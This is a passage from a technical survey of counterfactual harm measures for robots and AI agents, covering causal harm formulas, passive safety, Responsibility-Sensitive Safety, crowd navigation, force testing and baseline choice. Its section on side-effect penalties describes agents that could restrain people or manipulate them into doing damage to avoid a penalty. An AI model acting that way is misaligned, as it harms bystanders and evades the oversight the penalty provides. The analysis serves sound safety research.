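Richens, Beard and Thompson turned the comparative account into a formula in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). Their baseline is a default action $\bar{a}$, which need not be inaction. For the car it can be driving on carefully, so the coffee counts. If the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big).$$

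$U$ is the utility of an outcome, and $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced. A causal model describes how each variable depends on the others. Given what actually happened to a person, the formula uses this model to estimate how likely each outcome would have been for that same person under the default action. The harm is the average loss over those outcomes. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

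Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half the people who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Let $U$ be 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, with no treatment as the default.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who live | 80% | 80% |
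| Expected benefit | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Treatment 1 kills nobody, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.10. Equally many patients survive under both treatments, so a utility that depends only on survival ranks them equally. An agent that maximizes $U - \lambda h$ chooses Treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would also favour Treatment 1, and that any measure of harm based only on actual outcomes will contradict basic intuitions in some cases.

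*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example of how such caution can lower the total outcome. Four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the choices leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 and reduces the share of harmful choices to a quarter.

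The figure of 0.10 for Treatment 2 assumes that the treatment kills patients regardless of how their disease would have developed. The harm is 0 if it kills only patients who would have died of the disease, and 0.20 if it kills only patients who would have recovered. Survival rates in a trial would be the same in all three cases. The trial can't show whether the patients who died would have died anyway, because no patient both takes and does not take the treatment.

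*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* expresses this uncertainty as a correlation $\rho$ between a person's outcomes under two actions. Under the paper's normal model, the share of people who do worse under action $a$ than under the reference action $a'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that action $a$ is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. It harms 36% of people if $\rho$ is 0 and 13% if $\rho$ is 0.9. The data don't reveal $\rho$, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.

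An observer can't tell which alternative world an agent has assumed by watching it, either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that behaviour alone doesn't show how harmful an AI system believes its own decisions to be. In their medical example, two internal models fit everything the system has done so far but lead to opposite treatments once patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Similarly, two hospital robots could behave identically on every recorded delivery and still make different predictions about the loose trolley.

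### A ranking that goes round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a counter-argument with the same main title as the earlier paper, describe a problem that arises with three or more options. They use a simpler definition, on which a treatment harms a patient if the outcome is worse than under the alternative, however small the difference. Their example is hypothetical and concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become an active disease. The table lists the outcomes from worst to best:

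| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, all of whom do better than they would have without treatment. The one-sixth of patients who would have died untreated also do better, even if they end up with resistant tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off, depending on how much these two groups overlap, and the rest worse off.

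Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones likewise leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But compared directly with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off. Most of those patients have a resistant infection instead of a latent one.

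A hospital could make the same mistake with software updates for its robot. If it compares each version only with the previous one and counts how many people are better or worse off, it may accept two updates in a row and end up with a robot that is worse for most people than the original. Comparing every version with the same baseline avoids circular rankings, because each version then gets a single harm score.

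The problem arises because the definition counts people and ignores the size of each loss, so being saved from death counts the same as being spared some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among those who use a counterfactual notion of harm, but the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss, which is enough to prevent this circle. No patient's loss in going from no treatment to weak antibiotics can be larger than the sum of that patient's losses in the two separate steps. If the gains outweigh the losses in each step, they also do so in the direct comparison. This holds even if losses carry extra weight, as long as the weight and the utilities stay the same.

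The designer then has to assign a utility to each outcome, and the ranking depends heavily on these numbers. Sawant and Stensrud give three scales that all keep the outcomes in the same order:

| Utilities, from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

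The last two scales give opposite rankings. They differ mainly in how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one.

Sawant and Stensrud would stop comparing outcomes for each patient and define harm as a fall in average utility. Averages always give a consistent ranking once the utilities are fixed, and a trial can estimate them without assumptions about what would have happened to any one patient under the other treatment. But averages give Treatments 1 and 2 the same score, even though one kills people who would have recovered. They also let one person's gain cancel another's loss. For a bystander who never agreed to the robot's task, this seems a worse defect than an occasional circular ranking.

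### Actual causes and a default utility

The basic formula of Richens and colleagues still gives zero harm when the robot hits the nurse just before the trolley would have. If the default action is to wait, the trolley would have bruised her anyway. Their appendix handles pre-emption with a version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. In the trolley case, the model can assume that the trolley still rolls past without touching her, as it actually did. Without the robot's blow she would then be unhurt, so the bruise counts as harm.

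This creates a difficulty with the forklift, which also rolled past without touching the nurse, because the robot had pulled her away. If the model removes the pull but still has the forklift miss her, she again ends up unhurt, and the rescue looks like a plain harm. The designer needs a principle for treating the two cases differently.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another. It uses a definition by Halpern in which an action can cause an outcome even if the outcome would have happened anyway. The action counts as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while some other facts stay as they actually were. The paper also gives each situation a default utility $d$, the level below which an outcome is bad enough to count as a harm.

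Let $x$ be what the agent did and $o$ the resulting outcome, with utility $u(o)$. The action harms a person if, for some alternative action $x'$ and some outcome $o'$:

1. $u(o) < d$.
2. Doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

The harm is strict if it also meets a further condition:

3. $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would really have followed from $x'$, with nothing else kept fixed.

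For the robot and the loose trolley, let $R$ be 1 if the robot drives into the nurse and let $T$ be 1 if the trolley hits her. The trolley hits her unless the robot has knocked her away, so $T = 1 - R$. She is bruised if either is 1. Let the utility be 0 if she is unhurt and −1 if she is bruised, and set $d$ to 0.

In the actual world, $R = 1$ and $T = 0$, and she has a bruise. The utility of this outcome is below $d$, which meets condition 1. For condition 2, we keep $T$ at 0 and change $R$ to 0. Neither the robot nor the trolley hits her and she is unhurt, so the robot's blow caused the bruise. For condition 3, we change $R$ to 0 and let $T$ follow its equation. The trolley hits her and she has the same bruise. The actual outcome is no better than this one, so the robot has strictly harmed her.

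The forklift rescue meets the first two conditions in the same way. But if the robot doesn't pull her, and nothing else is kept fixed, the forklift crushes her leg. A bruised arm is much better than that, so the rescue fails condition 3. The robot harms her but doesn't strictly harm her, which is close to Shiffrin's view of rescues. A self-driving car that steers into the safety fence and injures its driver can be a similar case. Suppose the car would otherwise hit a stationary car in 8 seconds and the driver needs 10 seconds to take over. Handing over control would lead to a worse crash, so steering into the fence harms the driver, but not strictly.

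Applied to the other cases, with $d$ still set at being unhurt, the definition gives these results:

| Case | Harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Double blow | Yes, by the two robots together | Stopping one robot changes nothing, but stopping both leaves her unhurt |
| Parked robot fails to block the trolley | Strict harm, if blocking is among the alternatives | Blocking would have left her unhurt |
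| Robot doesn't open a door that the nurse can open herself | No | She arrives at her usual time, which isn't below $d$ if $d$ is set there |

Under Halpern's definition, each robot in the double blow is only part of a cause, much as in Parfit's treatment of the two shooters. The result for the parked robot may surprise a hospital that doesn't expect its delivery robots to stop trolleys. The hospital can leave blocking out of the model's list of alternatives, but it is then deciding what the robot owes bystanders when it chooses the model.

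The last row shows what the default utility is for. A courteous robot judged only against a wholly helpful baseline is penalised for every favour it doesn't do, because the nurse could always have been better off. The default utility adds a threshold to this counterfactual test, so an action counts as a harm only if the nurse could have been better off and also ends up below a certain level.

Beckers and colleagues let the threshold $d$ vary with the situation, which gives the definition much of its flexibility but leaves the hardest decision to whoever sets $d$. If the hospital sets $d$ at the utility of a 10-second wait, a robot can keep every nurse waiting for 9 seconds without harming any of them by this definition. The definition also determines only whether harm occurred, not how much, so it can't by itself set the size of a penalty. *Quantifying Harm* (2023), by the same three researchers,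 addresses how to measure the amount of harm.

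## What if the person causes the contact, or the robot is only standing in the way?

A nurse reading a chart bruises her knee when she walks into a robot that has stood in its charging bay since her shift began. The distance between them falls to zero, so the robot has broken its 0.5 m rule. Judged against inaction, the robot caused no harm, because it was doing nothing.

Comparing against a counterfactual baseline seems fairer in these cases. A limit on distance alone measures the gap between robot and person but not who closed it, so a hospital that counted breaches would rate a robot in a busy corridor as more dangerous than one in a quiet corridor, even if neither ever moved. Roboticists have fixed this in two ways: by excusing a robot that is at rest, and by stating in advance what each party has to do.

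### A limit that excuses a robot at rest

Passive safety requires only that the robot be at rest before any collision. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, settled for it because nobody can guarantee that a robot with limited sensors will never be in a collision. *SafeGuardPF* (2016) writes the rule in one line:

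$$v \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; D > 0,$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $D$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle. A stationary robot satisfies this whatever $D$ is, even while somebody leans on it.

A moving robot still has to keep enough distance to stop. *SafeGuardPF* gives a sufficient condition:

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}} > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(v+V)\right)$$

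Here $b$ is the robot's braking rate, $A$ its highest acceleration, $V$ the top speed of anything around it, and $\varepsilon$ the time between control decisions. The robot from the factory example moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes in 0.3 s. If it doesn't accelerate further and a nurse is walking at 1.6 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.89 m, the same as the sum of the first three terms of the factory's separation formula. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ raises the required distance to 1.26 m.

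Bouraine and colleagues built a controller that samples possible controls at each time step and discards any that would leave the robot unable to stop before a collision. The controller always keeps one safe braking manoeuvre in reserve, so it never runs out of permitted controls. It also assumes that something could emerge from any point at the edge of the robot's view. In one simulation, an object drove the robot back towards a wall, and the robot slowed, reversed and stopped before the object hit it. In another, 22 objects crossed the robot's area without reacting to it, and every collision happened while the robot was at rest.

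If everybody obeyed passive safety, there would be no collisions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that when others are careless, the rule at least keeps the impact small. If the nurse walks into a robot that is moving towards her at 1.0 m/s, the collision has about 2.6 times as much energy as it would if the robot had stopped.

However, a robot can satisfy the rule even if it rolls out of a side room, stops 0.2 m in front of a walking nurse and lets her run into it. Bouraine and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for future work, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to be at rest early enough for the other party to stop or get out of the way. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer also study this standard in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*. If the nurse needs half a second to notice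 the robot and another half second to slow evenly to a stop, she covers 1.2 m, so the robot has to be at rest before she is that close. This protects her only if she is looking where she is going.

Neither standard covers what the robot should do after contact. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a stationary robot that detects a bump within 45 to 95 milliseconds, depending on its bumper, and moves about 0.5 m away. Moving away seems right if the robot has trapped somebody's foot. But the one-line rule, read literally, forbids it, because the robot starts to move while $D$ is still zero.

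### Rules about who has to respond

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the car-technology company Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car on a motorway with other cars on every side can't ensure that none of them hits it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Its rules require a car not to hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. The car must also take care where it can't see, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

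The rule about hitting from behind gives a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. For illustration, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

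When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous and each car has a duty. After the response time, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and the front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If they collide, a car is responsible if it failed in its duty at any point after the danger began. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalizes this definition but points out that, when delays are included, it isn't obvious that an accident has a moment when the danger began. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

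RSS is still a fixed limit, since it checks actual speeds and distances against rules set in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a test closer to a counterfactual one, under which a car would count as careful only if it never affected other road users. The car could change lanes only where everyone else could carry on exactly as before. They rejected this test because they thought it would make the car block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and adds that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

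In the formula, $b_{\max}$ helps draw that line. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the distance would rise to 81.5 m. Every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values.

They extend the rules to pedestrians. For a person standing in a residential street, they assume a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s², so the person could move up to 0.5 m before stopping. A car must always be able to stop outside that radius. For a person running at 10 km/h, they say a car shouldn't enter the runner's path less than about 15 m ahead, although the same parameters seem to give only about 5 m. If the car enters farther ahead than that and the runner doesn't stop, the runner is responsible for the crash.

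By this reasoning, the nurse with the chart is responsible for her bruise. But RSS requires more of the robot than passive safety does. If she is about to walk into the robot from behind and the way ahead is clear, it has to roll forward.

The harder cases involve people who can't do their part. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, object that some people who share a road with automated vehicles may not know the proper response or be capable of it. A patient with a walking frame may not be able to stop as quickly as the formula assumes. Under RSS, she could be responsible for the collision, and a hospital that checked only whether the robot complied would find nothing to fix.

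### When no move is permitted

A strict limit can also leave a robot with no permitted way forward. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a crowd becomes so complex that the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Yet a feasible path typically exists, according to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013).

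Trautman and Krause found that a robot's freezing has little to do with its predictions of individual people or the uncertainty in them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could know everyone's path exactly and still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate.

For example, suppose two nurses are walking side by side down the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide. Together they take up 1.4 m, which leaves 0.5 m on each side. The robot is 0.5 m wide and must stay 0.5 m away from them, so it needs at least 1.0 m on one side. If it expects them to keep walking straight, it has to stop. But when they see it coming, they will probably move 0.5 m to one side, and then it can pass.

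The robot mistakenly predicts that the nurses will walk as they would if it weren't there. Their movement without the robot is a sensible baseline for measuring how much it disturbs them, but a poor prediction of what they will do when they meet it.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* concludes that the robot needs a joint model, in which everyone nearby takes part in avoiding collisions. The robot can then get through because its plan assumes that people will make room. A test that penalizes the robot for shifting people's paths would count the half-metre that both nurses move against it.

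In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead predicts where it would freeze or get in people's way, and steers round that zone. They report up to 50% more successful runs than earlier methods in challenging scenarios, and over 80% less freezing. The robot makes the detour so that pedestrians don't have to, but it needs somewhere to go. In the 2.4 m corridor, it could only wait in a side room until the nurses had passed.

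Passive safety gives a frozen robot no reason to move, and neither does a stepwise baseline, because freezing is the same as taking the no-op. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledge that braking and staying stopped forever would satisfy their rule, so they programmed their controller to prioritize controls that kept the robot moving.

### A robot parked in a doorway

At 9:55 a robot leaves its dock, and at 10:00 it stops in the doorway of the linen room to wait for instructions. At 10:05 a nurse comes for sheets. She stops 0.6 m away, sees that she can't get past, and goes round through another door, which takes her 40 seconds longer.

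| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance of 0.5 m | Kept |
| Passive safety | Kept |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | No time lost |
| Inaction baseline, starting at 10:00 | No time lost |
| Inaction baseline, starting at 9:55 | 40 s lost |
| Absent-robot baseline | 40 s lost |

Hirose and colleagues' baseline for *SACSoN*, in which the robot stops where it is, would also miss the delay. An inaction baseline that starts at 9:55 detects it only because the dock happens to be out of people's way. If the hospital had put the dock in the doorway, only the absent-robot baseline would detect the obstruction.

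This baseline also counts trivial effects, such as the extra half second it takes to walk round a robot in its proper bay. The hospital could ignore losses below 2 seconds, or use a fixed limit that forbids robots from stopping in a doorway for more than 10 seconds. Under the fixed limit, the robot would have left the doorway almost five minutes before this nurse arrived, so she wouldn't have had to go round it, and nobody would have had to predict what she would do. But someone would have to list the places where the limit applies, and if the list mentioned only doorways, a robot could stay parked in front of the only working lift.

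### Effects that pass through people's reactions

A robot can also change what people do without touching them or standing in their way. Suppose a wheelchair is blocking the robot's route. If the robot pushes the wheelchair in front of a fire door, a penalty on side effects will count the blocked door. If it beeps until an irritated porter pushes the wheelchair there, the effect is the same, but the porter carried out the last step.

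Turner discussed this problem in 2018. An agent that is penalized for everything people do in response to it has a reason to interfere with them to prevent their reactions, a tendency he called "clinginess".

His proposed remedy was to predict, at every step, what would happen if the agent took the next action in its plan and what would happen if it stopped there, and to compare the two. In both predictions, people respond to what they have seen the agent do. The agent is penalized only for effects that depend on its action and actually happen. If it pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, it isn't penalized for a broken vase, because the vase would have broken only if the agent had stopped after the push. The method is meant to leave people's own choices out of the penalty, so if the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it, the agent isn't penalized for the breakage.

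Turner saw that this creates the opposite problem, because the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage for it. He asked how a measure without value judgements could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action happens to come before the person's decision to break it. He suspected that some trade-off between the two problems was unavoidable.

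Krakovna replied that the incentive to work through people could be very bad. She was less sure that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would make it restrain them, since preventing people from acting is itself a large effect. She thought the agent might instead avoid influencing them unduly. She suggested that the real trade-off was between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but allows manipulation, while the inaction baseline does the reverse.

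Her argument against restraint depends on the size of the penalties. Suppose a confused patient has a 10% chance of following the robot out of the ward and falling, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 points, so the expected penalty is 10 points. If the penalty for holding the ward door shut is 5 points, the robot does better by shutting the patient in. If that penalty is 20 points, the robot would leave the door alone, but the designer would have to know how large a penalty to set for confining someone.

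Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" without giving the agent a strong reason to offset. He also questioned what an inaction baseline would contain. If an AI system did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another version. Similarly, a hospital would send a technician to a robot that never left its dock, so it would be wrong to predict that everyone would carry on with their day.

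### How many safe moves the robot leaves

George and colleagues avoid predicting reactions by measuring how many safe moves one party leaves another, whatever the other then does. For agent $i$'s effect on person $j$, the 2023 measure is

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_j(\text{norm}) - n_j(\text{actual})}{n_j(\text{norm})},$$

where $n_j(\text{actual})$ is the number of moves $j$ could make without a collision, given what everyone else is doing, and $n_j(\text{norm})$ is the number if $i$ had made its prescribed move instead. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero and keeps the result between −1 and 1.) A score of 1 means that $i$ has left $j$ no safe move, and a negative score means that $i$ has given $j$ extra room.

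The baseline is therefore what a norm tells the agent to do. The norms have to be consistent, so that nobody would collide if everyone followed them. In one of the examples, two agents share a lane on a grid. Call the one behind the nurse and the one ahead the robot. She has 3 safe moves if the robot comes one square towards her, 4 if it stands still, 5 if it moves on by one square and 6 if it moves on by two. These counts give the following scores:

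| What the robot does | Norm: stand still | Norm: move on 1 square | Norm: move on 2 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes 1 square towards her | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Moves on 1 square | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |

A parked robot is blameless if the norm is to stand still, but not if the norm is to keep the lane clear. A hospital could apply the first norm in charging bays and the second in doorways, which would match most people's judgement of the two cases without needing a baseline in which the robot is absent. The measure also applies to the person. If the nurse steps towards a standing robot under the first norm, she takes away one of its six safe moves and scores 0.17, while the robot scores 0.

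As with the double blow, if two agents block the same moves, the 2023 measure gives each a score of 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the moves of everyone in a group with their norms at once. In its simulation, a robot crossed the paths of seven pedestrians and hit four. When scored individually, the robot had restricted only three of the seven, and it scored 0 for two of the people it hit. By the group measure, it had restricted all seven, four of them jointly with another pedestrian.

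The original measure works only on a grid, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement. Someone still has to write the norms, and the 2023 work acknowledges that it is difficult to write them for every possible situation.

The measure also treats all moves as equally likely and is calculated for one instant at a time. Losing the only move that leads to the linen room counts no more than losing a move towards a blank wall. The robot that beeps at the porter scores 0 for the beeping, because a noise doesn't take away any of his safe moves.

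## Can each test be checked in practice, and can the two be combined?

An inspector can check a limit on contact force by letting the robot hit an instrument instead of a person. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now requires this test and doesn't accept a simulation or calculation in its place (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*). Engineers may use simulations only to find the points where a collision could happen. A counterfactual test can't meet this requirement, because one of the two outcomes it compares never happens and so can't be measured.

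### How inspectors measure contact force

*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes the usual design of the instrument, in which a layer of rubber or foam backed by a spring reproduces the stiffness of a body region. When the robot strikes the layer, a sensor behind the spring records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a thin film records the pressure. A filter removes vibrations above about 100 Hz, and the inspector compares the highest remaining force with the limit.

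The device used in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) has a small certified error, at most 3 N over a range of 20 to 500 N. But when Zimmermann and colleagues gave three commercial devices the same impacts, the peak forces they measured differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. The device with the heaviest moving parts also overshot by 10 to 25% in fast movements. Overestimating the force makes the robot run more slowly than it needs to. Underestimating it is more serious, and Hartmann and colleagues report that standard devices underestimate the peak force when an impact lasts less than about 0.01 s.

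The way the robot hits the device also affects the measured force. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N, with a spread of 44 N, against a limit of 140 N. If the spread is a standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about 17% of the impacts exceeded the limit. The researchers had put foam on the device, and they estimate that the forces would have been 117 ± 53 N without it, which would put a third of the impacts over the limit. They attribute the spread to off-centre hits and the exact timing of the stop command, so it is hard to tell how many of the high readings reflect a real danger.

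An inspector can deal with these errors by repeating the test and leaving a margin. If a device may read 10% low, the reading for a robot with a limit of 100 N should stay below 90 N. *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (ISO, 2023) describes test methods that let a second inspector repeat the measurement on the same robot.

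### The half of the comparison that never happens

The robot's log shows how long a nurse's trip took. Estimating how long it would have taken otherwise requires a model of how the corridor would have changed and how she would have responded.

The hospital can estimate the average delay without such a model by comparing randomly chosen days with and without the robot, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 15 s. The hospital would then need about 880 trips with the robot and 880 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of 2 s, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

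Logs from ordinary operation are cheaper. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a proposal for robots that compare the possible futures of their actions, prove that such logs can reveal the average effect of an action under certain conditions. Two of these are easy to violate:

- The log must contain everything that influenced the robot's choice and also affects the outcome. Suppose a remote operator makes the robot give way whenever a nurse looks hurried, and the log doesn't record who looked hurried. Hurried nurses walk faster, so giving way will seem to save more time than it does.
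- The robot must have tried each action in similar situations. A robot that always goes first provides no evidence about giving way.

Their second result, that even perfect experiments don't show what would have happened in a single case, is harder to work around. The medical trial of Treatment 2 had the same problem. The proof compares two models, in which $U$ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. In Model 1, both actions lead to the outcome $U$. In Model 2, the first action leads to $U$ and the second to $-U$. Since $-U$ has the same distribution as $U$, every experiment gives the same results under both models. But the choice of action never changes the outcome in Model 1, while in Model 2 it changes the outcome by $2U$.

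The same can happen in the corridor. Suppose the hospital finds that half of the nurses take 20 s to walk along it and half take 30 s, both with and without the robot.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who would take 20 s without the robot | Take 20 s | Take 30 s |
| Nurses who would take 30 s without the robot | Take 30 s | Take 20 s |
| Average change | 0 s | 0 s |
| Share of nurses who lose 10 s | 0% | 50% |

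The data are compatible with any share from 0% to 50%, and a million more trips wouldn't narrow that range. Knowing why some nurses are slower might narrow it. If they are pushing beds, they would be slow with or without the robot, which makes Model 1 much more plausible. But the hospital is then relying on an explanation as well as on measurements.

*WhatIf* relies on this kind of explanation. Suppose a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one and wants to know what would have happened if it had grasped the red block instead. The method has three steps:

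1. Infer the hidden conditions, such as mass and friction, from what actually happened.
2. Replace the push with the grasp.
3. Predict the result under the same hidden conditions.

For a nurse, the hidden conditions would include where she was going and how rushed she was, which are harder to infer than friction. Yang, Sun and Zhao designed experiments in simulators, where a researcher can copy a scene and try another action, but they have not yet reported results.

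### Whether both worlds should share the same chance events

In Krakovna's sushi example, the right comparison is with what would have happened on the same occasion. So if a nurse's pager calls her away during her trip, the baseline should include the call. Otherwise, the test will wrongly attribute the effects of the call to the robot.

This error can be large. Suppose Model 1 is correct, so the robot delays nobody. The hospital simulates one nurse with the robot and then draws another nurse at random for the baseline. In a quarter of such pairs, the nurse with the robot takes 30 s and the one without it takes 20 s, so a harmless robot seems to delay one nurse in four. The calculation also gives one in four under Model 2, although the robot delays half the nurses. Yang, Sun and Zhao make the general point that independent draws can overstate or understate harm.

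Sharing the chance events also makes the comparison more precise. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the two worlds and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the difference has the variance

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

If both standard deviations are 10 s, the variance of the difference is 200 s² for independent draws and 20 s² for shared events with a correlation of 0.9. With shared events, the hospital therefore needs a tenth as many simulated trips for the same precision.

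In a simulator, the programmer can use the same random numbers in both runs, but each source of chance needs its own sequence. If all events draw from one sequence and the robot's turn uses an extra number, every later event gets a different number, and the two runs diverge in ways unrelated to what the robot did.

A real corridor has no list of random numbers to reuse, and the robot may affect some of the events. The nurse's pager would go off at the same time either way, but whether she meets a colleague at the lift may depend on the 8 seconds she waited. The designer has to decide which events to hold fixed. A reasonable rule is to hold fixed whatever the robot couldn't have influenced and use the model to predict the rest, but the result still depends heavily on those predictions.

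### How the choice of baseline can hide a harm

Whoever chooses the baseline can lower the measured harm without changing the robot. When the robot went first at the corner, the nurse lost 8 s if the baseline is an absent robot, but nothing if the baseline is a robot that keeps its course. Even with an absent robot as the baseline, a model that assumes slower walking could predict that she would take 13 s without the robot instead of 10 s, which would cut the measured loss to 5 s.

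A supplier whose contract depends on a low harm score has a reason to prefer the kept-course baseline. Suppliers can also manipulate a force test, for example by choosing a favourable point of impact, but another inspector can reveal this by repeating the test on the robot's sharpest corner. Nobody can check the baseline this way, because the nurse's trip without the robot never happened and can't be measured.

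One safeguard is to fix the baseline beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging a software agent for the risk that each action adds compared with a "safe default". The contract fixes the default, and the operator can't change it after seeing the charge. Suppose an agent wants to delete 1,000 records, with an expected loss of $100. If the default is to log the proposal and delete nothing, the added loss is $100. If the operator could switch the default to deleting 900 of the records, the added loss would fall to about $10.

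A baseline fixed early can still be a poor one, because a supplier could negotiate a generous default before signing. The hospital would do better to choose the baseline or to ask somebody with no stake in the score to choose it.

What the baseline includes also matters when a limit depends on it. Marklund and colleagues define performance $V$ as catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number from 0 to 1, if

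$$V \le V^{\varnothing} - \eta\,(V^{\varnothing} - V^{\perp}).$$

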